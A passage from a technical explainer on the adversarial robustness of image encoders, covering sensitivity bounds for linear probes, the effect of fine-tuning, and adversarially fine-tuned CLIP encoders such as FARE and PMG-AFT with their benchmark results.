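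The limit is loose in practice. For an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and used for CIFAR-10, S was 0.98 and L(W) was 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. Builders can lower the limit by penalising large weights in the head. In the same test, such a penalty reduced L(W) to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46.

The theorem covers an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, because S uses the largest possible displacement. But in practice, Nern and colleagues estimate S by running an attack. A stronger attack could find a larger displacement, so the measured S is not a guarantee.

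### Why the limit does not survive full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning replaces g with a new encoder g′, which has its own sensitivity. The inequality still holds for g′ and its linear head, but the value of S measured on the public encoder no longer applies. The theorem does not cover non-linear heads, because their scores don't change in proportion to the embedding.

Nern and colleagues compared linear probes with fully fine-tuned models, starting from encoders adversarially trained with labels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack (both in percent) and sensitivity.

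| Encoder's training data | Task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 / 0.98 | 94.2 / 3.9 / 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 / 2.11 | 95.1 / 40.0 / 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 78.5 / 56.8 / 1.05 | 90.1 / 7.5 / 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 / 15.7 | 98.6 / 38.4 / 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 / 53.2 | 95.7 / 63.5 / 9.0 |
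| ImageNet | Scenes | 91.2 / 85.3 / 2.7 | 93.9 / 85.8 / 3.8 |

Fine-tuning destroyed most of the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on two of the three tasks. Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder increased robustness on the two tasks where the linear probe had failed. A high S before fine-tuning may therefore indicate that the encoder needs retraining for the task. This conclusion is tentative because it is based on only two encoders and three tasks.

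Robustness also depends on how long the builder fine-tunes the model. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (Li, 2025) evaluated 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Robustness at first improved along with accuracy, then peaked within about three epochs and declined. A builder who picks the epoch with the highest clean accuracy may therefore miss the most robust version.

### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

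Training CLIP from scratch on attacked images would be very expensive, so researchers fine-tune the released encoder. The two standard starting points are TeCoA (2023) and FARE (2024), which recent work such as *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) still cites. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the captions of their correct classes.

FARE needs no labels. It trains a new encoder g′ to keep the embedding of every attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, by minimising

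max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g′(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂²

This directly counters a downstream-agnostic attack that maximises L2 distance. Existing heads should keep working because the clean embeddings also stay close to the originals.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* compares FARE with ordinary CLIP on zero-shot classification. The attack used 100 steps of projected gradient descent at only 1/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

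| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 15 other datasets, clean | 15 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4 | 3.8 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| FARE | 54.9 | 26.0 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

FARE lost 12.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and still misclassified about three quarters of attacked images. Its accuracy under attack varied widely between tasks, with 72.9% of STL10 images classified correctly but only 14.0% of cars.

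Later methods are designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Pre-Trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which keeps the features of attacked images close to those the original model produces. PMG-AFT raised average robust accuracy by 5.0 points and clean accuracy by 8.7 points over the best earlier method.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains on captions instead of class labels. Compared with TeCoA and PMG-AFT, its method improved average robust accuracy by about 12% at a budget of 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255, and lost less clean accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports better clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods across 15 datasets, including at budgets above 1/255. These comparisons use different training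 data and attacks, so they do not show which encoder is strongest.

The choice of attack can change the results considerably. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested ordinary CLIP with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. At 1/255, average accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 0.05%, well below the 7.9% in the projected gradient descent test above. The datasets differ slightly, but testing encoders with projected gradient descent alone probably overstates their robustness. The study also found that penalising large shifts in the embedding during adversarial fine-tuning helps preserve clean accuracy, whereas the PMG-AFT study found no benefit from such a penalty.

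These tests are stricter than most tests of builders' defences, because the attacker uses the hardened encoder's own weights and knows the classes. A downstream-agnostic attacker knows less and should do no more damage at the same budget. But X-Transfer allows perturbations of up to 12/255 and DTA up to 10/255, while these CLIP results cover only 1/255 to 4/255. The results also come from zero-shot classifiers, so they don't show how much robustness remains after a builder fine-tunes the encoder for a new task.
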